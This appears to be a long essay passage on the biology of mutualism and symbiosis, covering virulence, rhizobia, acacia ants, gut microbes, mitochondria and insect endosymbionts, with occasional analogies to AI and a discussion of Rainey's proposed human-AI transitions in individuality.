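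An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a fast-growing alga sheds twice as many cells per day as a slow one but shortens its host's life by a quarter. If it spreads through the water, it does better than the slow alga, because it sheds 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times as many cells over the host's life. If it can pass only to the host's offspring, the extra cells don't help it spread, and the host's shorter life may leave it fewer offspring to pass to. But even an alga that spreads through the water does worse if it harms its host too much. If the fast alga shortened the host's life by 60%, it would shed only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as many cells as the slow one. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm the algae caused and the algae's own fitness, and they suggest that this may help keep infectious symbioses stable.

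In his dissertation, *The evolution of cooperation and conflict, experimental model systems and theory*, Joel Sachs forced two different viruses to travel together through fifty cycles of infection in bacteria. The viruses evolved to package their genomes into a single particle, and one lost the ability to infect cells on its own.

These experiments establish that the route of transmission can make a symbiont more or less harmful, but the route does not reliably predict which partnerships in nature are good. In *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite-mutualist continuum*, Drew, Stevens and King find general experimental support for the rule that inheritance favours less harmful symbionts than spread between hosts does. In one experiment on the common pill bug, researchers blocked inheritance of the bacterium *Wolbachia* and passed it between hosts instead, and it multiplied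 throughout the body and was no longer benign. But some inherited microbes, including some *Wolbachia* strains, are parasites. They turn a host's sons into daughters or kill them, because only females pass the bacteria on. Many mutualists also spread by infection, and a comparison across species found no sign that inheritance came before mutualism. Drew and colleagues also report that shifts from mutualism to parasitism appear rare in nature, though they happen readily in the laboratory.

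AI models spread mostly among unrelated users, so a model lineage's success is only loosely tied to how any one user fares. Much of any protection against harmful systems therefore has to come from the equivalent of partner choice and sanctions.

### Gut microbes and the host's control of them

A person's gut holds hundreds of species of bacteria. Some come from the mother around birth, but others arrive later from other people and the surroundings, so children do not inherit the whole community from their mothers. The bacteria also evolve inside their host. Drew and colleagues describe an experiment in which harmless *E. coli* adapted to the inflamed guts of old mice through mutations in genes for coping with stress, some of them associated with virulence. The same bacteria evolved differently in young mice.

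A gut cannot confine each microbial strain to its own compartment, as a soybean can. Kevin Foster, Jonas Schluter and colleagues proposed in *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash* (2017) that hosts instead control the conditions under which the whole community competes. Other strains can free ride on any strain that helps the host, but the host benefits directly from any trait of its own that keeps the community useful.

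A host can influence which bacteria grow in its gut in several ways. The immune system releases antibodies and antimicrobial molecules into the gut. The gut lining secretes mucus, which keeps most bacteria at a distance and supplies sugars that only some of them can digest. The lining also keeps oxygen scarce, which favours bacteria that ferment fibre over those that grow faster with oxygen, including some that cause disease. Diet determines which foods reach the microbes. None of these mechanisms requires the host to identify free riders. They favour kinds of bacteria that tend to be useful, so a harmful strain that thrives in the same conditions can also grow.

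The leash argument is a claim about evolution, so it is harder to test than the soybean's sanctions. Removing part of a mouse's immune system and watching its bacteria change can show that immunity shapes the microbial community, but not that immunity evolved to make the microbes useful. It could have evolved just to keep out infections.

### Whether microbes steer their hosts

In *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* (2014), Joe Alcock, Carlo Maley and Athena Aktipis suggested that microbes might also control their hosts. They argued that natural selection favours microbes that make their host eat foods that benefit the microbes, even when those foods are bad for the host. Microbes might act on taste receptors, reward pathways or the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and the brain, to produce cravings or a low mood that lifts only when the host eats those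 foods. They cited, among other evidence, a finding that people who crave chocolate had different microbial products in their urine from people indifferent to it, even on identical diets. This association could arise without any microbe benefiting from the craving.

Replying in *Why does the microbiome affect behaviour?* (2018), Katerina Johnson and Kevin Foster accepted that gut microbes affect behaviour but doubted that they evolved to do so. A strain that makes a substance to change the host's appetite faces the free-rider problem too, because the extra food also feeds rivals that don't make the substance. They thought the effects were more likely to be by-products. Microbes release chemicals as they grow and compete, and hosts have evolved to respond to those chemicals or even depend on them.

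Johnson and Foster have the better argument for a crowded gut, but it weakens as one strain comes to dominate, because that strain then keeps more of the benefit from manipulating the host. Alcock and his co-authors likewise expected more manipulation in less diverse guts. Experiments on mice raised without microbes have shown that microbes change behaviour, but this cannot settle the dispute because both sides expect it. A better test would put two strains in the same gut, identical except that only one makes the substance that changes the host's diet, and measure whether that strain gains more from the change.

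The free-rider objection is weaker for AI. If one company's model handles most of a person's conversations, any extra use that results from its influence on that person goes mainly to the same lineage, and few rival models benefit without contributing.

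## Experiments on mutualisms that turn harmful when conditions change

On coral reefs, cleaner fish eat the parasites on larger fish and often damage their scales. A fish with many parasites benefits from this, but a fish with few may lose more from the damage than it gains. The relationship can therefore shift from mutualism to harm without a change in either species. *Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions* (Bronstein, 1994) uses the term "conditional outcomes" for results that depend in predictable ways on the circumstances in which two species meet.

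Resources, other species and the partners' own numbers can all change the outcome of a mutualism. Plants given extra phosphorus shed some or all of the root fungi that normally supply it. Bronstein's main example is treehoppers, sap-sucking insects that ants guard in return for their sugary waste. Cushman and Whitham kept ants off some plants in Arizona, and in 1985 and 1987 those plants had 54 to 68% fewer treehoppers than plants with ants. In 1986 the ants made no detectable difference, although they were as common as before, because the spider that hunts treehoppers was rare that year. Treehoppers in large groups survived 40% better because they attracted more ants, but neighbouring groups competed for ants and each got less protection. Under some conditions, ants eat the insects they usually guard.

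Changed conditions can alter how much partners help or harm each other without any evolution, as happened with the treehoppers. One partner can also evolve so that it helps less or abandons the partnership. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) also lists switching to a new partner as a possible outcome. To find out whether a partner has evolved, biologists can return it to the old conditions. If it helps as much as before, the change was probably only a response to its surroundings.

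### How often the effect changes sign

In 2014, Scott Chamberlain, Judith Bronstein and Jennifer Rudgers combined 247 published studies of mutualism, competition and predation. They measured how much each effect varied in size between conditions and whether its sign changed, as Hoeksema and Bruna (2015) explain in *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions*. Size varied about equally in all three. The sign changed most often in mutualism and least often in predation, though mutualism and competition did not differ much. Effects varied most between places and along physical gradients, and least with the presence or absence of a third species.

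This ranking does not mean that mutualisms usually turn harmful. *Context Dependency in Bark Beetle-Fungus Mutualisms Revisited* (Six and Klepzig, 2021) cites three other meta-analyses in which the average effect seldom fell to zero or below. In one, root fungi routinely helped plants grow regardless of soil nutrients. In another, ants that protected plants nearly always benefited them and only occasionally gave no benefit.

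The results are compatible, because an effect can be positive on average and still change sign in some places. Some of those changes may be due to chance. If a fungus increases plant growth by only 5%, a few unlucky plots can make it look harmful, whereas a predator's effect on its prey is usually too large for chance to reverse its apparent sign. *Addressing context dependence in ecology* warns that statistical problems, confounding factors and differences in method can make a relationship look more variable than it is.

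### Acacias without large herbivores

The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa houses ants in hollow, swollen thorns and feeds them nectar. The ants attack animals that feed on the tree. Four ant species compete for the trees. The most common, *Crematogaster mimosae*, defends its tree fiercely and raises its young only in the swollen thorns. *Crematogaster sjostedti* defends the tree less and nests in tunnels that beetle larvae bore through the wood.

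In 1995, researchers in Kenya fenced six four-hectare plots to keep out wild herbivores heavier than 15 kg, and left six similar plots open. Ten years later, Palmer and colleagues (2008), in *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, compared the trees and their ants in the two sets of plots. The fenced trees provided less nectar and fewer swollen thorns. The ant *C. mimosae* occupied over 30% fewer trees than in the open plots, its colonies were 47% smaller, and it responded 50% less aggressively when researchers disturbed a tree. It also tended sap-sucking insects, which feed on the tree, on 19.4% of branches, compared with 9.7% in the open plots. *C. sjostedti* occupied twice as many trees as in the open plots and became the most common ant.

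The trees had not evolved, since they were 47 to 70 years old and most had been growing for decades before the fences went up. Earlier experiments had also shown that fenced trees reduced their ordinary thorns and could be induced to grow them again. Trees occupied by another ant, *Crematogaster nigriceps*, which prunes their buds, maintained their nectar and swollen thorns even inside the fences. Palmer and colleagues suggest that the tree responds to this pruning as it would to a browsing animal.

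It makes sense for a tree to give ants less if supporting them uses a lot of its resources. Stanton and Palmer (2011), in *The high cost of mutualism*, note that three meta-analyses found a surprisingly weak link between ants' protection of plants and how well those plants grow, survive or reproduce.

The savings came with a risk, because in eight years of records on more than 1,750 trees, those with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly and died at twice the rate of the others. When researchers removed this ant from some trees, attacks by wood-boring beetles fell by 77% over 18 months, so the ant does seem to cause beetle damage. The evidence that it also kills trees is weaker, because the survey was observational and weak trees may be more likely to end up with *C. sjostedti*. Palmer and colleagues also don't report more tree deaths overall inside the fences, and after ten years, trees of the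 size they studied were about as dense there as in the open plots.

The same partnership can fail while the tree still needs protection. Riginos, Karande and colleagues studied places in Kenya where the big-headed ant had arrived within the previous 10 to 15 years (*Disruption of a protective ant-plant mutualism by an invasive ant*, 2014). It had almost wiped out three of the four native ant species, and elephants did more damage to the trees there.

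### Gut bacteria without fibre

Some gut bacteria can eat the mucus that protects the gut wall. In 2016, Mahesh Desai and colleagues tested what happens when these bacteria lose their usual food, fibre. They gave mice raised without microbes a community of 14 well-studied human gut species and withheld fibre from some of the mice. According to the same group's summary in *Dietary Modulation Alters Susceptibility to Listeria monocytogenes and Salmonella Typhimurium*, the bacteria in the fibre-deprived mice broke down more mucus and eroded the mucus layer. These mice also became more susceptible to *Citrobacter rodentium*, a mouse pathogen that researchers use to study dangerous strains of *E. coli*.

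*Deprivation of dietary fiber in specific-pathogen-free mice promotes susceptibility* reports that mucus was also thinner in fibre-deprived mice with ordinary gut communities, which are far more complex than the 14-species community. Three bacterial enzymes that break down mucus became more active, and one that digests plant material became less active. For *Akkermansia muciniphila exacerbates food allergy in fibre-deprived mice*, researchers fed ten mice a fibre-free diet for 40 days and ten others standard chow. *Akkermansia*, which specialises in eating mucus, made up 5.7% of the bacteria in the fibre-free group and 1.7% in the other. Several other laboratories have also found that mucus erodes without fibre, according to *Diet-driven differential response of Akkermansia muciniphila modulates pathogen susceptibility*.

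None of this requires evolution, because the bacteria already had the enzymes and the species best able to live on mucus simply became more common. The size of the effect in people is less clear, because most people in Western countries eat some fibre, though too little. Diet also has effects that don't depend on gut bacteria, since it changed how susceptible mice without any gut microbes were to *Listeria* and *Salmonella*.

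### *Clostridioides difficile* after antibiotics

*Clostridioides difficile* is a gut bacterium that many people carry without symptoms. Antibiotics taken for another illness can kill the bacteria that limit its growth. It then multiplies and releases toxins that cause severe diarrhoea. The usual treatment is another antibiotic, such as vancomycin, which also harms other gut bacteria, so the infection often returns.

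In 2013, Els van Nood and colleagues tested whether replacing the lost bacteria would stop these relapses. *Impact of Case Definitions on Efficacy Estimation in Clinical Trials* describes how they randomly assigned patients with recurrent infections to one of three treatments. The first group took vancomycin for four days, had their bowels flushed and then received a solution of a donor's faeces through a tube into the small intestine. The second took vancomycin for 14 days, and the third took vancomycin and had their bowels flushed. The third group let the researchers separate the effect of the donor's faeces from that of the flushing. A patient counted as cured if the diarrhoea caused by *C. difficile* had stopped and not returned after ten weeks.

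One infusion cured 13 of 16 patients (81%). Vancomycin alone cured 4 of 13 (31%), and vancomycin with flushing cured 3 of 13 (23%). The trial was small, the patients knew which treatment they had received, and the researchers stopped the trial early because the infusions were working so well. These limitations could exaggerate the benefit, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

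The trial is strong evidence that people benefit from an intact gut community, but it doesn't identify which bacteria protect them, since faeces contain hundreds of species as well as viruses and chemicals. It also measured only the effects on the human hosts. They had lost protection because antibiotics killed the helpful bacteria, not because the bacteria had become harmful or evolved to help less.

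### Root bacteria that evolved to help less

The best evidence for an evolved loss of cooperation comes from a field in Michigan. Since 1989, researchers there have added nitrogen fertiliser to one plot in each of six pairs and left the other unfertilised. Clover in nitrogen-rich soil has less need for rhizobia, the root bacteria that supply it with nitrogen.

In 2015, Dylan Weese and three colleagues reported that clover given rhizobia, its nitrogen-fixing bacteria, from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass than clover given strains from the unfertilised ones. All the plants grew in the same conditions, so the difference came from the bacteria. Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016) compared the group's 63 strains genetically in *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia*. Later work traced the reduced benefit to changes in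 a plasmid, a loop of DNA that carries the genes for the partnership and that bacteria can pass to one another.

Strains grown in a laboratory are only a small sample of what lives in soil. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026), Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues inoculated 288 clover seedlings in a greenhouse with soil from 48 cores. They had taken the cores in July 2022, when some of the plots had been fertilised for 33 years. They gave the seedlings no nitrogen, so the plants depended on whatever bacteria the soil contained. After eight weeks, plants given soil from the fertilised plots had 55% less biomass above ground than plants given soil from unfertilised plots.

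Two changes in the bacteria contributed to this. The clover's main partner was about three times rarer in the fertilised soil, so some plants formed no nodules. In the nodules that did form, a low-quality version of the plasmid was more than 28 times as common. The spread of the poor plasmid is an evolutionary change, whereas rarity alone is an ecological one, because good partners can become scarce without getting worse.

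Bedwell and colleagues conclude that each change caused roughly half of the loss. They attribute a loss of 0.44 standard deviations of plant growth to rarity and 0.25 to the plasmid, but the data were too uncertain to show which effect was larger. The plasmid's effect was not quite statistically significant in that analysis (*P* = 0.069). In a simpler comparison, plants whose nodules contained mostly the poor plasmid were clearly smaller.

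It is less clear why the poor plasmid spread. The fertilised plants may have punished bad partners less, or grasses that thrive on fertiliser may have crowded out the clover and left the good bacteria with fewer hosts. Mathematical models by Stuart West and colleagues predict that soil nitrogen should hardly affect how much the bacteria evolve to help. But *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* points out that those models assume plants keep punishing even slightly inferior strains when nitrogen is plentiful, which few experiments have found. The same paper cites a field study in which different ways of managing crops had little effect on the bacteria's cooperation. That is some evidence against the Michigan result, though the treatments also changed the soil's structure and organic content.

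An evolved change may be hard to undo. The poor plasmid was already common when the group first sampled the plots about 15 years earlier, and it has persisted. Adding good bacteria to the soil might help, but Bedwell and colleagues warn that the established strains could outcompete them.

### When one side no longer needs the other

For both the acacias and the clover, the trigger was that the plants needed their partners less. Without browsing animals, the trees had less need of guards, and with fertiliser, the clover had less need of nitrogen from bacteria. Tim Hoek and colleagues isolated this cause more cleanly by growing two strains of yeast together, each of which made an amino acid that the other needed but could not make. When both amino acids were scarce in the surroundings, neither strain could survive alone. As the researchers added more of both, the strains came to need each other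 less, and then to compete. *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, a commentary on this experiment, adds that a partner that takes many resources to support can also become a burden when resources are very scarce.

The gut mutualisms broke down even though the need for them remained. Mice still needed protective mucus and their bacteria still needed food, but the diet no longer supplied that food. The patients with *C. difficile* still needed the bacteria that antibiotics had killed. A mutualism can therefore fail because one side stops providing its benefit or loses its partner, even when both would be better off continuing.

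Rare but severe need can also preserve a partnership better than constant mild need. A model by John Jaenike, in Hoeksema and Bruna's chapter, follows insects that inherit a bacterium which protects them from a deadly parasite. Mothers fail to pass it on to 3% of their offspring. If the parasite attacks 5% of insects in every generation, the share carrying the bacterium settles at 40%. If it instead attacks every insect in one generation out of 20, the average risk is the same, but only carriers survive each outbreak. The share then falls slowly from near 100% to about 54% before the next outbreak, and averages about 74%. The model assumes that the bacterium doesn't reduce the insects' survival or reproduction between outbreaks, and a large reduction could reverse the result.

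A species may also abandon a partner it no longer needs. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate times that seed plants abandoned a widespread group of root fungi. The loss was stable only where the plants had taken up other root partners or evolved another way of getting nutrients. Because the evidence comes from comparing living species, it can show what accompanied each loss but not what caused it.

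None of these studies is about AI, so applying them to AI is an inference. By analogy with the plants, an AI lineage could abandon people only if it had another source of what they supply. The acacias suggest that trouble could start earlier and without any change in the AI. If an AI company came to earn most of its money from a few large customers, it would have less reason to keep its service good for everyone else, and it could cut back far faster than a tree can.

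### How often mutualisms break down

In 2006, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms searched evolutionary trees for cases where mutualisms had broken down. They found that few lineages had evolved from mutualists into parasites, while many more had gone back to living independently. In 2017, Megan Frederickson argued more broadly that biologists had little evidence for the common view that mutualisms are always close to collapse.

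Part of the dispute is about what counts as cheating. Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, in *Cheaters must prosper*, note that most researchers think cheating is common and very damaging, but they argue that the usual definitions don't reliably identify the partners that threaten a mutualism. As the title implies, cheating has to benefit the cheat, or natural selection will not spread it. Six and Klepzig distinguish cheats, which descend from cooperators, from inefficient partners and from outside species that exploit the partnership. By their standard, *C. sjostedti* would be a cheat only if its ancestors had cooperated with the tree. The Michigan bacteria are stronger candidates, but nobody has shown that the poor plasmid spread because its carriers saved energy by helping less.

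Evolutionary trees built from living species may also undercount breakdowns. Six and Klepzig point out that partnerships that turn harmful often dissolve or end when one lineage dies out, so biologists seldom see them in their harmful state. The rarity of parasites is therefore weaker evidence that mutualisms are stable, but this does not show that hidden breakdowns are common. To measure the rate of breakdown directly, biologists would have to follow many partnerships for decades, as they have in Michigan, including some they had no reason to expect to fail.

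## Genomes of permanent partners: mitochondria and insect bacteria

Some partners can no longer live apart. Nearly every animal, plant and fungal cell contains mitochondria, which descend from a bacterium that began living inside another microbe more than a billion years ago. Genomes preserve part of that history, because genes a partner no longer needs tend to decay and disappear.

Free-living relatives of that bacterium typically have a few thousand genes. Human mitochondria have 37, of which 13 code for proteins. Even the most gene-rich mitochondria known, in single-celled organisms called jakobids, have only about a hundred. Many of the missing genes disappeared, while others moved to the nucleus, where the cell keeps most of its DNA.

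A gene moves from a mitochondrion to the nucleus in several steps. A mitochondrion breaks open, and a piece of its DNA ends up in a chromosome in the nucleus. For a while the cell has two copies of the gene. If the nuclear copy becomes active and its protein acquires a tag that directs it back into the mitochondria, mutations can destroy the original copy without harm. From then on the mitochondrion depends on the nucleus for that protein. Human mitochondria contain more than a thousand kinds of protein, and the cell makes nearly all of them from nuclear genes. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter, uses this kind of protein import to distinguish organelles such as mitochondria from bacteria that merely live inside a cell.

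The host also gave up producing energy at its own outer membrane. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* points out that once the mitochondria had taken over that job and the nucleus had taken over their genes, each partner preserved the other.

### Inheritance through one parent

Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. If both parents passed them on, two lineages would compete inside the same offspring, and the one that multiplied faster could win even if it supplied less energy. Inheritance through one parent prevents this competition but creates another conflict, because mitochondria in a male are not passed on. The same conflict explains why some *Wolbachia* strains favour their hosts' daughters over their sons, according to *Positive selection on mitochondria may eliminate heritable microbes from arthropod populations*.

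More than a billion years of shared inheritance have not entirely removed the conflict, which can still cause male sterility in plants. Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A mutation in its mitochondria stops it making pollen, and the plant uses the resources it saves to make ten extra seeds. Its mitochondria now pass to 110 offspring instead of 100. But each copy of a nuclear gene has a one-in-two chance of passing to any given offspring, so its expected number of descendants falls from 100 to 55. Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production, and many plant species have such genes.

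Inheritance alone may not make a symbiont helpful. In the model from *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, selfish symbionts prevail when hosts are few, because chance then largely determines which hosts reproduce. If each host carries 1,000 symbionts and selection is equally strong within and among hosts, helpfulness evolves only when there are more than 1,000 hosts. If a quarter of hosts also pick up a symbiont from outside in each generation, the threshold doubles to 2,000. If half do, helpfulness does not evolve however many hosts there are.

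### An infection that amoebae came to need

In 1966, bacteria infected a strain of amoebae that the biologist Kwang Jeon was growing in his laboratory, and most of the amoebae died. Jeon kept the survivors, each of which carried tens of thousands of bacteria. By 1972 he could report that they could not live without the infection. When he moved a nucleus from an infected amoeba into the body of an uninfected one, the resulting cell was viable only if live bacteria were present.

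The change took only a few years, though one laboratory strain cannot show how often infections end this way. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, a review of how mitochondria arose, cites such cases as evidence that an exploitative relationship can become permanent.

Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls a symbiosis addictive when the symbiont takes over or becomes part of a basic process in the host, creating a need that did not exist before. Some bacterial plasmids create such a need by producing both a poison and its antidote. If the poison outlasts the antidote, a cell that loses the plasmid dies, even though its ancestors never needed the plasmid.

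Removing a symbiont can therefore be a misleading test of whether it benefits its host. Jeon's amoebae may have gained nothing from their bacteria compared with amoebae that had never been infected, but the bacteria would still look helpful because the amoebae did much worse without them. A study that took AI away from people who had already reorganised their work around it would have the same problem.

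### Insect bacteria that decay

Aphids live on plant sap, which contains plenty of sugar but too few of the amino acids they need. A bacterium called *Buchnera* makes those amino acids inside special aphid cells, and mothers pass the bacterium to their young. The partnership is more than 160 million years old, and neither partner can reproduce without the other, according to *Cooperation, communication, and co-evolution*. *Buchnera* in pea aphids has about 600 genes, while its relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000.

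Free-living microbes can lose genes too, but *Buchnera* has little chance of getting them back because it is shut inside its host, where it cannot exchange DNA with other bacteria. Each young aphid also receives only a small fraction of its mother's *Buchnera*. When the population shrinks like this in every generation, a slightly harmful mutation can spread to the whole population by chance. Without a source of undamaged genes, these mutations accumulate, a process geneticists call Muller's ratchet. The review *Extended genomes* describes inherited symbiosis as easier to enter than to leave. It reports that the ratchet has left *Buchnera*'s proteins very sensitive to heat, which may limit where aphids can live.

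Cicadas have become more dependent on their symbionts. They drink an even poorer sap and rely on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, for amino acids and vitamins. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* describes how, in some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that live in separate cells, each with only some of the original genes. One lineage can lose a gene as long as another keeps it, but the cicada then needs both.

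Together the lineages still have all the genes that the single ancestor had, so the cicada now has to maintain several lineages to get what one used to provide. It also has to pass every lineage to each egg. If a necessary lineage makes up 1% of the *Hodgkinia* cells, an egg that receives 200 cells at random has a 13% chance of missing it, but with 1,000 cells the chance is about 0.004%. Cicadas do seem to compensate by giving their eggs more *Hodgkinia* cells. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* cites earlier work in which mothers with unsplit *Hodgkinia* gave their eggs about one *Hodgkinia* cell for each *Sulcia* cell. The ratio was 2.4 where *Hodgkinia* had split into six lineages, and 11.2 in the species with the most complicated splitting.

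*No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* reports DNA and RNA sequencing from several cicada species, which found that the bacterium *Hodgkinia* does not make up for the scarcity of some genes by using them more. Even so, some of the cicadas with the most fragmented *Hodgkinia* emerge in their billions in North America, so the hosts can survive in large numbers despite the burden of this decay. In 2018, Yu Matsuura and colleagues reported that several Japanese cicada species had replaced *Hodgkinia* with a fungus closely related to ones that parasitise cicadas.

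### Captives or beneficiaries

Biologists usually call these partnerships mutualisms. In 2017, Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon objected that there was little evidence the bacteria gain anything, and that many of them look more like captives. The same year, Keeling's group published an example involving *Euplotes*, a single-celled pond organism that needs a bacterium called *Polynucleobacter* to survive. The group concluded from the bacterium's genome that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in fresh bacteria from the water and discards the old ones, whose genomes have changed greatly in captivity. In UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), Keeling said the relationship was "more like death row than cooperation", since the bacterium is safe and well fed only for a while.

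The best evidence about who benefits from a symbiosis comes from partners that can still live apart, because biologists can compare their fitness together and alone. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, made this comparison for a single-celled host and the algae that live inside it. Living together reduced the host's fitness in dim light but increased it in bright light, when the algae could make more food. The algae had lower fitness inside the host at every light level. Lowe and colleagues attribute the partnership's persistence to the host exploiting the algae.

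Nobody can compare mitochondria or *Buchnera* inside a host with versions that live alone, because no such versions exist. Their genomes show their ancestry, which genes they have lost and which partner now makes each protein. This is good evidence of dependence but not of mutual benefit, because a mutualist and a captive would both lose the genes for living alone.

Old genomes also reveal little about how a partnership began. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman's *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (2024) finds the best clues in younger partnerships. A comparison of 25 genomes of *Arsenophonus*, a group of bacteria that includes free-living forms and insect symbionts, suggests that the genome grew when the bacteria first moved into insects. They had lost a defence against foreign DNA and gained genes for dealing with hosts. The genome shrank only later, so the oldest symbionts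 no longer show this early growth. Brockhurst and colleagues think exploitation by hosts is a more likely origin than mutual benefit, because two unrelated species that have just met are unlikely to share interests.

Even the host's gain from mitochondria is disputed. Many biologists think the extra energy made complex cells possible, and Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, suggest it prepared the way for later steps such as multicellular life. But *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* cites evidence that many features of complex cells evolved before mitochondria, and that complex cells turn resources into new growth less efficiently than simpler ones.

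A captive lineage can also be an evolutionary success. Mitochondria live in nearly every animal and plant, so their lineage has very high fitness. It is unknown whether the lineage would have done worse outside host cells, since its free-living relatives include some of the most abundant bacteria in the oceans.

### Could humans and AI become one individual?

The merger that produced mitochondria is an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as one. According to Athreya and colleagues, such a transition requires that neither partner can live without the other and that the two always reproduce together. Figs and their wasps meet only the first condition, because they reproduce separately. In their model, dependence evolves faster than joint reproduction, and either can remain incomplete. Growing dependence on AI is therefore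 weak evidence that a merger will follow.

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, thinks outside rules could supply the joint reproduction. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he illustrates this with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. His colleagues put both strains into each of 60 small wells, making 60 communities. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, both strains survived.

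The mixed communities had parents and offspring only because the experimenters moved the cells. Rainey expects the strains to eventually evolve ways of staying together without help, but that prediction comes from a mathematical model, and the experiment did not test it.

For people, the outside rule could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a device for each child. Children would then inherit their parents' genes and an AI shaped by their parents' use. If some of these pairs of person and AI had more children than others, selection would act on the pair. Rainey thinks this would make people more dependent on their devices until the law was no longer needed. Mitochondrial inheritance leads him to suggest that the AI should come from one parent. He also worries that a state or religious group could tamper with what is passed down.

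By that reasoning, a family that passed down hammers could become a human-hammer individual. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that a hammer would adapt to people far more slowly because it cannot learn from its owner and respond. That is a difference in speed, and both cases would still need a rule that keeps the tool in the family.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2025 opinion article. In their scenario, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI coordinated information and decisions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These signs show that AI may affect who has children, but they don't show that children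 inherit it. Rainey and Hochberg also warn about AI that evolves on its own.

### Three routes and the case of firms

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) adds that one partner can come from inside the other's lineage. Some contagious cancers began as an animal's own cells and now spread between animals as separate lineages. AI likewise began as a human product, and Rainey thinks people may miss a transition because they are used to seeing AI as a tool. He describes three ways AI and people might combine, and discusses firms separately.

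| Arrangement | What reproduces | What the next generation inherits | Closest thing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that persists and gets updates | People only | Human genes, but no AI particular to the family | Large language models |
| AI lineages that reproduce and pair with people | People and AI | Both partners, if the pairs stay together | Digital organisms in simulations, without human partners |
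| AI handed from parent to child | The human-AI pair | Human genes and the parents' version of the AI | Phones and subscriptions that parents pass on |
| Firms that copy their AI into new firms | The firm | Routines and knowledge stored in the AI, with new staff | Franchises and spin-offs |

A persistent AI system could change which people have the most children. But if every family uses the same system, a couple who do well with it cannot pass on a better AI than a couple who do badly. The human-AI pair has no offspring of its own, so selection cannot improve it as a unit. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only together with particular AI systems.

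A human-AI pair can have its own heredity if AIs reproduce or if families hand them down, because successful pairs can then produce new pairs that resemble them. For reproducing AIs, this works only if the human and AI lineages stay together from one generation to the next. If each child picked an AI from an unrelated line, the two lineages would be more like figs and wasps, which depend on each other but never merge.

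Firms might reach this point sooner. They vary and compete, but in Rainey's view they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, training and decision-making methods were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and build a similar firm. Markets would then favour the systems that produced the most successful copies, and the firms would hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

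Franchises already copy manuals, recipes and training, so firms have some heredity even without AI. A portable AI could make the copies more exact and retain experienced staff's knowledge after they leave. But a new branch under the same owner is closer to growth than to reproduction, so the comparison with reproduction works best for firms that later compete independently.

### The mitochondrion's place

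Rainey's main warning is that people could end up essential but subordinate to the AI they created, if it were better placed to coordinate reproduction and information. The precedent is the complex cell, which formed when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which governs the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control. Hochberg is less worried, and points out that earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable organisms. That may reassure someone who cares about the organism as a whole, but it leaves open how life would go for the people who became part of it.

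The cell is an ambiguous precedent, though. The host microbe also ended up with most of the genes, so we cannot tell from this case whether control goes to the host or to the partner that handles information. If families handed down AI, each AI would spread only when its family had children. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, a symbiont in this position evolves to serve its host, as long as hosts are numerous and symbionts rarely move between them. People are numerous, but software moves between strangers so easily that the second condition would be hard to meet.

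The warning is more convincing for firms, where the AI gets copied and the people are replaceable. Employees would be less like mitochondria, which a cell inherits, than like *Polynucleobacter*, which *Euplotes* picks up and later discards. Unlike those bacteria, employees can leave and have children whatever happens to the firm, so they would have more reason to worry about their working lives than about their evolutionary fitness.

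### What would have to be inherited

Rainey's papers set out conditions but do not measure AI passing through families. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the latest paper does not predict a transition. Others doubt the whole idea. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduce a collection of papers on whether human societies are becoming higher-level individuals. They deliberately end it with Daniel McShea, who gives four reasons to think no such transition has happened, is under way or is likely soon.

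The family version can be tested because it requires something about the AI to differ between families, pass from parents to children, and affect how many children the next generation has. The model is a poor candidate, because millions of unrelated people use the same one and companies replace it within months, while a human generation lasts decades. The family's own data, such as an assistant's stored memories, instructions and settings, could last if it were carried over to each new model.

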